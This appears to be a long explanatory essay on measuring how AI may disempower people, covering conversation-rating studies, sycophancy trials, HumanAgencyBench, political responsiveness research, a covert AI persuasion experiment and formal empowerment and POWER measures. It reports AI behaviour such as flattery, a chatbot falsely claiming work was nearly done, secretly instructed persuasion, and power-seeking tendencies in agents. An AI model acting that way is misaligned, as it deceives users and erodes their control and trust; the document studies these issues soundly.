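In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with most of the increase after May 2025. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs began to rise around June, reached roughly 1 per cent of rated conversations in August, and then partly declined.

The release of new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, is unlikely to fully explain the increase. Anthropic released them at about the time it began, but the rates climbed over several months and did not jump on release. A change in topics can't fully explain the increase either. People began to rate more conversations on sensitive topics, but the rates rose within those topics too.

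The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed. Suppose that in one month 1,000 users each rate a conversation, 300 of them to complain about broken code, and 40 of the conversations (4 per cent) are flagged. A better model then fixes the code, and those 300 people stop giving ratings. The same 40 conversations are now 5.7 per cent of the total, though nobody's judgment has got worse. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude their troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and think several probably operated together.

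### Whether training rewards it

If users like these answers, training on users' preferences could produce more of them, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used AI to help write 360 artificial conversations, each ending in a request that invited a disempowering reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then took larger and larger batches of these answers and picked the one in each batch that the preference model scored highest. If the model favoured disempowering answers, the share of picked answers that were disempowering should have grown with batch size.

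It stayed roughly level. The preference model neither encouraged such answers much nor discouraged them, so using it to train a model would leave the problem roughly unchanged.

One test conversation shows how hard it is to decide which answers are disempowering. A tired user who has not eaten by one o'clock and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers advise eating first. The first gives orders, and the preference model scores it 0.838. The second ends by asking what seems more doable, and scores −0.139. The researchers' grader counted the first answer as disempowering, but many people would call it the more helpful of the two. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes judged answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best", and that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

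### Three weeks of flattery

An experiment can show how similar people respond to different assistants, which records of past conversations cannot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with different instructions. People in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

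People with the flattering assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. This gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with them.

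A survey of general mood would have missed all this, because emotional wellbeing did not differ among the three AI groups. Ratings of the conversations would have favoured the flattering assistant. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to keep using the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

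The trial supports the idea that people can be pleased with an assistant while it changes whom they turn to. It gives less support to the idea that their judgment got worse. The flattering assistant made people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and it did not change their intellectual humility (openness to being wrong). The differences were small, and three weeks is too short to know whether they would grow. The trial also did not test whether people's decisions matched their values.

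### People who feel more capable

Many regular users think AI has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of them daily chatbot users, between April and July 2025. The participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. They most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their lives.

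One participant, a business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it. She believed it had helped her leave a religious cult and raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay and the respect of her male colleagues. Other participants had doubts. An American data analyst caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb".

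Participants generally did not feel that AI helped them influence the labour market, the government or the technology itself. A German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness". This resembles relative disempowerment because people feel more capable in their own lives but no better able to affect the systems around them.

Google funded the study and employed several of its authors. The researchers deliberately recruited heavy users, so people who had tried AI and given up were unlikely to be included. Beacock and colleagues say that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be gains in confidence without new skills. People with unstable lives and little support gained the most. Perhaps AI helps most where other help is missing, but people without other help may also be the least able to check its answers.

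Other evidence suggests that people who feel in charge are often right. A Stanford group analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, using summarised data that Anthropic made available to outside researchers (Anthropic, 2026). In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its work before using it. But in more than half of the conversations, people delegated tasks with real consequences, and people varied in how well they understood what they got back.

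People can also notice when an assistant takes over. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), 401 people wrote about things they were grateful for with help from an AI. One version of the AI suggested wording, and the other only asked questions. Most wellbeing measures rose, and positive mood rose more with suggested wording. But among people who saw suggestions, those who accepted more of them found the system more pleasant to use and felt less ownership of the text and less control over it. Everyone in the experiment used AI, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the assistance. Still, wellbeing and perceived control need not rise together, so measuring both will sometimes reveal a loss that a satisfaction question misses.

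### How the assistants behave

Researchers can test what assistants do when someone tries to hand over a decision, rather than relying on users' answers to questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours. It checks whether assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, and keep social boundaries. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. A second model marked each of the assistant's replies out of ten, deducting points for listed faults, and the researchers converted the averages to percentages.

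The revised version covers 25 models. The table gives a selection of scores, with the average of all six behaviours in the last column.

| Model and release date | Asks clarifying questions | Leaves important decisions to the user | Keeps social boundaries | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 89.2 | 54.6 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 18.2 |
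| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 8.7 | 80.5 | 21.0 | 38.2 |
| Grok-4, July 2025 | 78.3 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking), August 2025 | 81.4 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 52.7 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, August 2025 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 23.9 | 53.4 |

Newer models were much better at asking questions, but Claude's score for social boundaries fell from about 90 to 24 in less than a year. A developer's models can therefore get worse at one of these behaviours while becoming more capable. The newest models in the table date from August 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

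The scoring also depends on contested views about what supports agency. An assistant loses points for agreeing to act as a companion, although an adult may knowingly want one. The 468 people who scored a sample of the replies agreed only weakly with one another. The AI scorer matched their average score better than individual people did, so it predicts average opinion well, but that doesn't settle what agency requires. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target. The benchmark can show that an assistant has become more willing to take decisions away from people, but not whether any real person has lost the ability to make them.

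### Telling a real gain from an induced one

Rhonda may be right that AI has given her more control over her life. But it may have only made her feel more in control, or changed her idea of what she wanted. She would sincerely give an interviewer much the same account in each case.

A longitudinal study could separate these possibilities if it began before people had used the assistant much. Researchers would record each person's priorities and upcoming decisions, randomly assign participants different assistants or none, and follow everyone for a year or more. They would need evidence beyond self-reports, such as pay records, tests of factual beliefs, and judgments of whether each decision fitted the priorities the person stated at the start. People can change their minds for good reasons, so a mismatch would not prove harm. But if mismatches were more common with one assistant than another,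 the assistant would be a likely cause.

A sharper test would vary what the assistant recommends. Suppose 3,000 volunteers have to choose between two training courses of similar merit. One third get an assistant that leans towards course A, one third get one that leans towards course B, and the rest get one that recommends neither. All three assistants give the same facts. If 60 per cent of the first group choose A and only 40 per cent of the second group do, then, apart from chance variation, the assistant's leaning decided the choice for at least

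60% − 40% = 20%

of people. If both groups feel just as strongly as the third that the decision was their own, their sense of agency has failed to register the influence. If people choose in line with the priorities they recorded earlier, whichever assistant they have, their confidence is probably justified. Volunteers would have to agree in advance that their assistant might be biased, which could make them warier than ordinary users.

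The study would have to be long because an assistant's influence can grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an assistant's influence increases as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the assistant's own answers drive this change. A test before launch might find that no single answer could do much harm, yet reveal little about a user who has stopped checking answers after six months. Researchers should therefore plant occasional poor but harmless advice throughout the study and record how often people reject it. They should also include a period without the assistant to see whether people can still decide well alone.

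### Why single conversations cannot show society-wide loss

Even a perfect classifier of conversations would miss a small influence on many people. If ten million people ask the same assistant about a pension reform and it slightly favors the same side each time, every conversation may look harmless, but the combined effect could decide a referendum. Researchers would find this effect only by comparing people who used different assistants, or none. Conversation data would also miss decisions that institutions make automatically, without consulting anyone.

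Sharma and colleagues see a possible link between distortion in individual conversations and gradual disempowerment. They think people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If these teams outcompete people working without AI, but the teams' work systematically expresses different values, more and more of the important work in the economy and culture could drift away from what humans value. But they also say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of this distortion.

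This is because their definition concerns how well people understand and act within their circumstances, however narrow, so even a prisoner can count as empowered. In the invented country, a tenant might ask an honest assistant how to get a different flat. The assistant could explain the rules accurately, help her work out what she wants and leave the decision to her. Opus 4.5 would rightly rate the disempowerment potential of that conversation as "none", even though no official could change how the housing system allots flats.

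## Getting what one wants and having a say in it

Suppose the housing system gives this tenant exactly the flat she hoped for. She will tell an interviewer that she is satisfied, and it will be true, but her answer won't show whether her wishes had anything to do with the result. The British political philosopher Brian Barry asked about cases like hers in a 1980 article, *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, and used a simple equation to separate the two:

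success = decisiveness + luck

Success is the probability that a person gets the outcome they want, whatever the cause. Decisiveness is the probability that the person's own choice changes the outcome. Luck is the probability that they get what they want although their choice made no difference. Success is the sum of decisiveness and luck. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper by the economist Annick Laruelle and colleagues, gives a precise version of this equation that holds for any voting rule and any pattern of votes. It suggests "irrelevance" as a better name for luck.

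### Three votes and a good guesser

Three tenants share a boiler and decide by majority vote every evening whether to heat all three flats. Each wants heat on half of the evenings, independently of the others. A tenant's vote decides the result whenever her two neighbours disagree, which is half the time. On a quarter of evenings both neighbours want what she wants, so she gets it however she votes. On the remaining quarter they outvote her. Her decisiveness is therefore 1/2 and her luck 1/4, and her success is their sum, 3/4.

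Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that calculating success or decisiveness requires knowing how people vote as well as the voting rule. Suppose that on four evenings in five the weather is either so cold or so warm, with equal probability, that all three tenants want the same thing, and that they form their wishes independently on the remaining evenings. The majority rule is the same, but each tenant's success rises to 0.95 because her neighbours agree with her more often, while her decisiveness falls to 0.10.

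When every combination of votes is equally likely, twice a voter's success equals one plus her decisiveness, as in the original example (2 × 3/4 = 1 + 1/2). Some voting theorists have treated success and decisiveness as the same quantity on two scales, but *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all combinations are equally likely. For the tenants who share the weather, the formula would give a decisiveness of 0.90, nine times the true figure.

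Now the landlord fits a separate valve for each flat and replaces the vote with an automated administrator, which sets the heating without asking anyone. It guesses each tenant's wish correctly on 95 per cent of evenings. Success is again 0.95, but decisiveness by vote is 0, so all the success is luck in Barry's sense. Part of the improvement comes from the valves, since a single setting for all three flats could satisfy at most three-quarters of the tenants on average if their wishes were independent. Most tenants would probably welcome the change.

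### Why responsiveness is not enough

The administrator's tenants don't seem merely lucky, because its decisions vary with what they want. Responsiveness is meant to capture how much outcomes change when people's preferences change. A simple estimate for one tenant is the chance of heat on evenings when she wants it minus the chance on evenings when she doesn't. For the administrator, that is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

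| Arrangement | Success | Decisiveness by vote | Estimated responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, independent wishes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote, wishes mostly shared | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Administrator guesses each wish | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |

The administrator scores higher on this estimate than an ordinary vote, and the same as a vote among people who mostly agree. The estimate is misleading when people mostly agree, because the weather affects both what the tenant wants and how the vote turns out. If she alone changed her mind, the heating would change only one time in ten.

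A researcher could test what an administrator responds to by looking at evenings when one tenant's wish differs from everyone else's, perhaps because she has a visitor who feels the cold. If her flat still gets the heat she wants, the administrator is responding to her. If it doesn't, the administrator was probably guessing from the weather. But an administrator with good enough sensors would pass this test every time and still leave her with no way to insist on anything, because it follows her wishes on the landlord's instruction, and he could change that instruction.

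### What if the administrator wanted something else?

The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around this kind of dependence. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that one person dominates another if the first has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the second's choices, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kindly master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination.

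His account suggests another way to test control, by asking whether outcomes would still follow people's wishes if the administrator, or whoever instructs it, preferred otherwise. Suppose the landlord decides to save fuel and orders the heating off. Tenants who want heat still get it in a building where each flat has a switch that the administrator can't override. In a building without such switches, they get none, and responsiveness drops from 0.90 to 0 overnight. The two buildings' heating records might have been identical for years before the order.

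An investigator therefore has to find a past conflict between the landlord and the tenants, or stage one. The landlord could agree to a trial week in which the administrator has orders to keep the heating off, and inspectors check whether the tenants can get it turned back on. The trial has to be realistic, because a landlord who knows it will end in a week has little reason to resist the tenants.

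In 2008 the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disputed Pettit's claim that unused power makes people less free. They argued that freedom depends on how probable interference is and how many options it would remove. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the landlord will turn the heating off this year, a tenant's expected success falls only from 0.95 to about 0.946, because even with the heating off she gets her way on the evenings when she doesn't want it. Carter and Kramer would count that as a small loss of freedom. Pettit would say that she still depends on the landlord's will, however kind he is likely to be.

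The probability that the landlord will turn against his tenants is worth recording, as well as his power to do so. Even if that probability is only one in a hundred each year, the chance that it happens at some point in twenty years is about 18 per cent, and without a switch the tenants might never get the heating back. The estimate also depends on conditions that can change. If landlords have been considerate because they needed tenants' rent, their past behaviour is a poor guide to how they will act when they no longer need it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to bring about that kind of change.

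Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) raises a different objection. The tenants' protection against the landlord ultimately depends on other people, such as neighbours, voters and the police, and enough of those people acting together could take away anyone's heating. If the mere power to interfere counts as domination, nobody can escape it. This is a good reason not to use non-domination as a pass-or-fail test. A measure could instead record how many people would have to cooperate, and how openly, to cut off a tenant's heating. The number matters in practice because one landlord with a password can act far more easily than half the city can act together.

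### How political scientists measure responsiveness

Researchers can't stage a trial week for a national government, so they compare opinion polls with what the government later does. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, sets out the usual equation:

policy = α + β × preferences + error

The slope β is responsiveness, or how much a proposal's chance of becoming law rises with public support. The constant α raises or lowers that chance at every level of support.

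The best-known estimates come from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 questions about proposed policy changes from American surveys between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with median incomes, as a proxy for average citizens, and among people at the 90th income percentile, as a proxy for economic elites. They also recorded interest groups' positions.

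Average citizens' support predicted policy well when it was the only predictor in the model, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added elites and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, while elites had 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, repeats their view that ordinary citizens still often win, but as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory", which in Barry's terms means that nearly all of their success is luck.

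### How agreement hides who decides

This conclusion is hard to establish because the two income groups want much the same things. The correlation between their levels of support was 0.94, where 1 would mean that one group's support perfectly predicted the other's. When people nearly always agree, it is hard to tell from the outcomes whose wishes counted.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted majorities in the same data. Most middle-income and most high-income people agreed on 1,594 proposals, about 90 per cent of the total. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. But 67 of the middle's 87 wins were proposals it opposed that failed. When only the rich wanted a change, it happened 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when only the middle wanted it.

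A single success rate doesn't show this difference between obtaining a change and blocking one. *Success versus decisiveness* illustrates this with a unanimity rule. If the three tenants needed a unanimous vote to turn the heating on, one who wanted heat would get it a quarter of the time, and one who didn't would always get her way. In the invented country, every citizen who liked the old method of allotting flats has been successful for twenty years. Only the success rate of the people who wanted the method changed would show that the country can no longer change it.

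Another critic, Bashir (2015), tested Gilens and Page's statistical method on artificial data in which he knew each group's true influence and the groups agreed about as often as in the real data. When he set the coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of the elites, the method still estimated it as near zero in over 20 per cent of trials. Gilens disputes the simulation, but some of Bashir's other findings don't depend on it. Gilens and Page's model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and it correctly predicted almost as many policy changes after he swapped the coefficients of the two income groups. Because the swap made so little difference, it is hard to be confident that one group influences policy and the other doesn't.

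Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, had earlier argued that middle-income people would have got much the same policies even if the government had followed only their preferences. His *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) gives an invented example in which 72 per cent of middle-income people and 60 per cent of the rich want more school funding, while 52 per cent and 40 per cent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by twelve points on each proposal, but both prefer school funding, so a government that followed either group would be more likely to pass that. In the real data, the two groups' support correlated at 0.68 even on proposals where they differed by more than ten points.

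Gilens objected that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this figure came from 5.1 per cent of the proposals, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. They are partly arguing about different things. Enns is describing how often the middle got the policies it wanted, which does seem close to how often the rich did. That can't settle whether the middle had any influence, which is Gilens's concern.

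Influence matters most when people want different things, and Enns's 2015 paper contains a good example. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans agreed far less than the income groups did. For proposals in surveys from 1999 to 2002, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, adoption closely followed strong Republicans' support (a coefficient of 0.79) and barely followed strong Democrats' (0.10, too small to distinguish from zero). Strong Democrats got little protection from happening to agree with those in power, and people might get no more if their interests came to differ from those of the companies and AI systems that run their economy.

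### A trap in looking only at disagreements

One remedy is to study only the proposals on which groups disagree. Gilens did this in earlier work, using proposals where support differed by more than ten points, and found that policy was almost unrelated to what poorer Americans wanted. Enns's 2026 paper argues that restricting the proposals in this way produced the result.

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper in a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), where a reader illustrated the problem with a small example in a comment. Suppose a government gives equal weight to the rich and the poor, so that a proposal's chance of adoption is the average of their support.

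| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four proposals, the chance of adoption rises with each group's support. If a researcher keeps only B and C, where the groups disagree, the chance is 50 per cent whether 30 or 70 per cent of the poor are in favour. Neither the poor nor the rich then appear to have any influence, although the government responds to both.

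In Gilens's data, the rich appeared influential and the poor did not. Enns attributes this to proposals being more likely to pass, at any given level of support, when the rich liked them more than the poor did. Combining these proposals with the ones the poor liked more makes the line relating support to the chance of passing steeper for the rich and flatter for the poor. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

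Gelman accepted the point about method but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. If proposals pass more often when the rich like them more than others do, he argued, that sounds a lot like an advantage for the rich. Enns replied that this would be a different mechanism, in α rather than β, which nobody has yet explained. He also doubted that this pattern helps the rich, because it includes proposals that most of them oppose. They agreed that the data contain almost nothing about the very wealthy. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two Californian schoolteachers earn.

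Enns has made the claim of near-zero influence hard to defend, but he has not shown that influence is equal. By his own account, these data can't settle how influence differs between income groups, and finding no difference would not prove that politicians respond to everyone. He does find that policy follows the whole public's preferences, even after allowing for interest groups. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that outcomes fit the preferences of the rich better overall, though results varied considerably between studies and statistical models. So there is fair evidence that the rich get more of what they want, but weaker evidence about how much of it they cause.

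Anyone trying to tell whether citizens or AI systems were deciding a country's policy would face the same difficulty. If the systems mostly recommended what citizens wanted anyway, the historical record would look the same whoever was deciding. A government could prepare for this by writing down, before each important decision, what its AI advisers recommend and what a random panel of citizens wants. It should keep the cases where the two agree, to avoid Enns's trap, but the disagreements would be the most informative. These would accumulate slowly. Branham and colleagues found 185 in 22 years of surveys, and even with that many, chance could move the share that citizens won by about seven percentage points either way.

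The panel would also need to propose questions of its own. Polling companies mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, so a poll-based measure misses issues that never reach the agenda. In the invented country, surveys might never ask about abolishing the housing system, and that omission would make the country look more responsive than it is.

### When people's wishes move towards the outcome

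All these measures compare outcomes with what people want, so a score can rise because the outcomes changed or because the wishes did. If an administrator left the heating off and convinced the tenants that cold rooms are healthy, their measured success would rise even though the rooms were no warmer. Adaptive preferences, where people come to want what they can get, can have the same effect without anyone persuading them.

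AI systems can persuade people in conversations arranged for the purpose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found them reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans chose their issues and prepared in advance. A company or government that wanted to change opinion quietly would face a different task, because people seldom ask a chatbot about any particular policy.

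Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

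The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, the first of which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of it would probably fade. In a related test on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations shrank to 0.10 after three weeks.

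One obstacle to the secret persuasion was that the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent never came across the subject. But a lack of chances can't have been the only obstacle, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations and changed their views no more than the rest. Another may be that a passing remark of about fifty words is a weak argument.

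Participants with the secretly instructed chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it afterwards. But they trusted it just as much as other participants trusted theirs, and used it about as often. A company that monitored only trust and usage would have seen no sign of the persuasion.

The experiment is reassuring about one kind of covert influence, a restrained instruction about a single policy over two months. Velez and colleagues did not test a model trained to be more persuasive, which developers could also make, and their participants knew the study might expose them to persuasion. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, but an eight-week study can't rule out a slow change over years, or one that spreads across many subjects at once.

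Their design also suggests how to repair the measure. A country could keep a random group of volunteers on assistants that independent auditors had checked for political slant, and use their opinions to estimate what the public would want without the influence. Suppose 40 per cent of the volunteers favour a basic income but 61 per cent of everyone else does, and the government introduces one. The government has followed current majority opinion, but judging by the volunteers, most people would have opposed the policy if the assistants hadn't changed their minds.

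The comparison is limited because the volunteers would still talk to their neighbours and read the same news, so some of the influence would reach them too. A gap between the groups also wouldn't prove manipulation, since people may change their minds after hearing a good argument. To tell the difference, someone would have to read what the assistants had told them. Another approach is to count the goals people could attain if they had them, rather than relying on their current wishes.

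## Formal measures of what people can bring about

Researchers in robotics and AI have devised formal measures of what someone can bring about, mostly for agents in small simulated worlds. They model the world as a set of possible states, where a person's actions affect which state comes next.

### Empowerment: how many results a person can choose between

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to later states. A channel is anything that carries information, such as a telephone line, and its capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender could get through it. Here the person is the sender, her actions are the signals, and the later state of the world is what arrives.

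Write s for her present situation, A for her action and S′ for the later state. Her empowerment is

E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what she did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. The difference measures how much the observer learns about the later state from her action. "Max" means the calculation uses the mix of actions that makes this difference largest. When n states are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

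Suppose the invented country's housing office used to let a moving tenant choose any of eight vacant flats, and always gave her the one she chose. If she chooses each with a probability of 1/8, an observer starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about which flat she will get and has none left after hearing her choice, so her empowerment is 3 bits. An automated manager then takes over, renovates two of the flats and offers only those, which leaves log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If tenants rated their old flats 6 out of 10 and rate the renovated ones 8, satisfaction rises by two points while empowerment falls by two bits. If the manager ignored the tenant's choice, her empowerment would be zero because every action would lead to the same state, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains.

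The random mix of choices is used only to score the tenant's situation, not to describe how she would pick a flat. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) distinguishes this mix from what an agent actually does. A tenant who would have taken one of the two renovated flats anyway still loses two bits, and a control measure should show that loss.

### POWER: how well a person could do at many goals

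Empowerment does not measure whether the results are worth choosing between. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and calls its measure POWER. The paper studies whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but the formula can score a person's situation equally well.

They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a score. D is a probability distribution over reward functions, so it describes the goals a person might have and how likely each is. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. V(R, s) is the total discounted score that she would collect, starting from s, if she pursued R perfectly. Then

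POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V(R, s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the score for where she already is, which she can't affect. The fraction turns a total into an average per step.

If the tenant's score for each flat is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she stays in the flat she picks, her POWER is the expected score of the best flat on offer. For n flats this is n/(n + 1), so the manager reduces it by a quarter, from 8/9 (0.89) to 2/3 (0.67), whereas empowerment falls by two-thirds. POWER puts more weight on the last few options than empowerment does. Going from two flats to one would reduce POWER by another 0.17, not much less than the 0.22 lost in going from eight to two.

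The result depends heavily on D. If an analyst assumes that everyone loves renovation and that the two remaining flats would each score between 0.8 and 1, the better of the two averages 0.93, and the manager appears to have increased the tenant's POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end gets the maximum score if the only goal in D is to be there. Basing D on a survey of current wishes would therefore reintroduce the problem of adaptive preferences, so D has to include goals that few people currently hold.

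POWER also assumes that people pursue their goals perfectly. By that standard everyone has the power to win a lottery, since some ticket will win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues offer a variant that uses the best plan the agent knows. If the housing office would grant any of eight flats but the tenant could find only three in its listings, her POWER in this variant would be 3/4 instead of 8/9.

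### Counting the goals people can attain

Limited knowledge is central to a measure that *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes as an objective for AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version largely from axioms. For each goal g that a person might have, both versions measure how likely she would be to attain it if she tried.

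In the 2026 version, a goal is a set of states in which she would have what she wanted. Her capability C(s, g) is 1 if the goal is already attained and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise it is γ times the capability she can expect to have in the next state, where γ is a discount for delay. Her power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where Σ adds up all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

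If each flat is one goal and the delay is negligible, the tenant again has 3 bits under the old office and 1 bit under the manager. The measures differ when requests can fail. Suppose she may request any of the eight flats but half of all requests fail. Each capability is 1/2, the sum is 8 × (1/2)² = 2, and her power is 1 bit, the same as if she could reliably choose between two flats. Her empowerment is 1.5 bits.

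A person's capabilities depend on a model of how she would behave. In the 2025 version, she sometimes follows habit and otherwise chooses imperfectly, guided by what she expects other people to do. She also allows for the worst action the AI hasn't committed to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham then work out what would actually happen if she behaved this way. For example, if a tenant wrongly believes that appeals never succeed, she won't lodge one, so winning an appeal adds nothing to her power even though the tribunal would have found in her favour.

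In the same model, a control panel that nobody understands gives little power. Suppose a tenant is eight times as likely to select the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With two flats on the list, she has 0.66 bits of power. With eight she has 1.19 bits, but with a hundred she makes so many mistakes that her power falls to −0.84 bits, less than if she could be sure of attaining a single goal. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options for such a person, with ζ = 2, is about seven.

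This tenant loses 0.53 bits under the manager's restriction, whereas a tenant who never made mistakes would lose 2. A manager could therefore justify short menus just by assuming that tenants are easily confused, so that assumption needs evidence from someone other than the manager.

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation includes the AI's help. If the AI, like the considerate landlord, would do whatever a person asked, the calculation counts all of it as something she can bring about, although she would lose it if the AI stopped helping. Heitzig and Potham suggest partly correcting for this by assuming a small chance at every step that the AI breaks down or turns against people. Goals that a person could attain only with its help would then count for less.

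### Adding up people and years

To score a whole population, Heitzig and Potham combine the power of each person h, written Iₕ, as

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ(s)),

where Σ now adds up people and ξ, a positive number, sets how much inequality matters. People with little power contribute large terms to the sum, which lower P, and people with enormous power contribute almost nothing.

Suppose four people have 1 bit each. With ξ = 1, the sum is 4 × 1/2 = 2, so P is −1. An AI system then takes away three people's only choice and gives the fourth person 20 bits. The sum rises to just over 3 and P falls to about −1.58. Simply adding the bits would instead show a fivefold gain, from 4 to 20.

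The choice of formula therefore determines whether concentrated power counts as a loss. In the outcome Davidson considers most likely, where a few people end up with most of the influence, P would fall but a plain total might not. Heitzig and Potham chose their formula because disempowerment was their main worry, and they admit that some of their axioms may look extreme. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two things, and with ξ = 10, no gain to 1,023 such people can. Someone who cared only about humanity's total influence relative to machines would reject this property, but it suits a measure of most people's influence.

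P falls by one bit whenever the population doubles, even if nobody's power has changed, so an analyst comparing two decades would have to average over people instead of summing over them.

Long-term power, L, combines the values of P in successive years:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + δ·2^(−ηP₁) + δ²·2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ].

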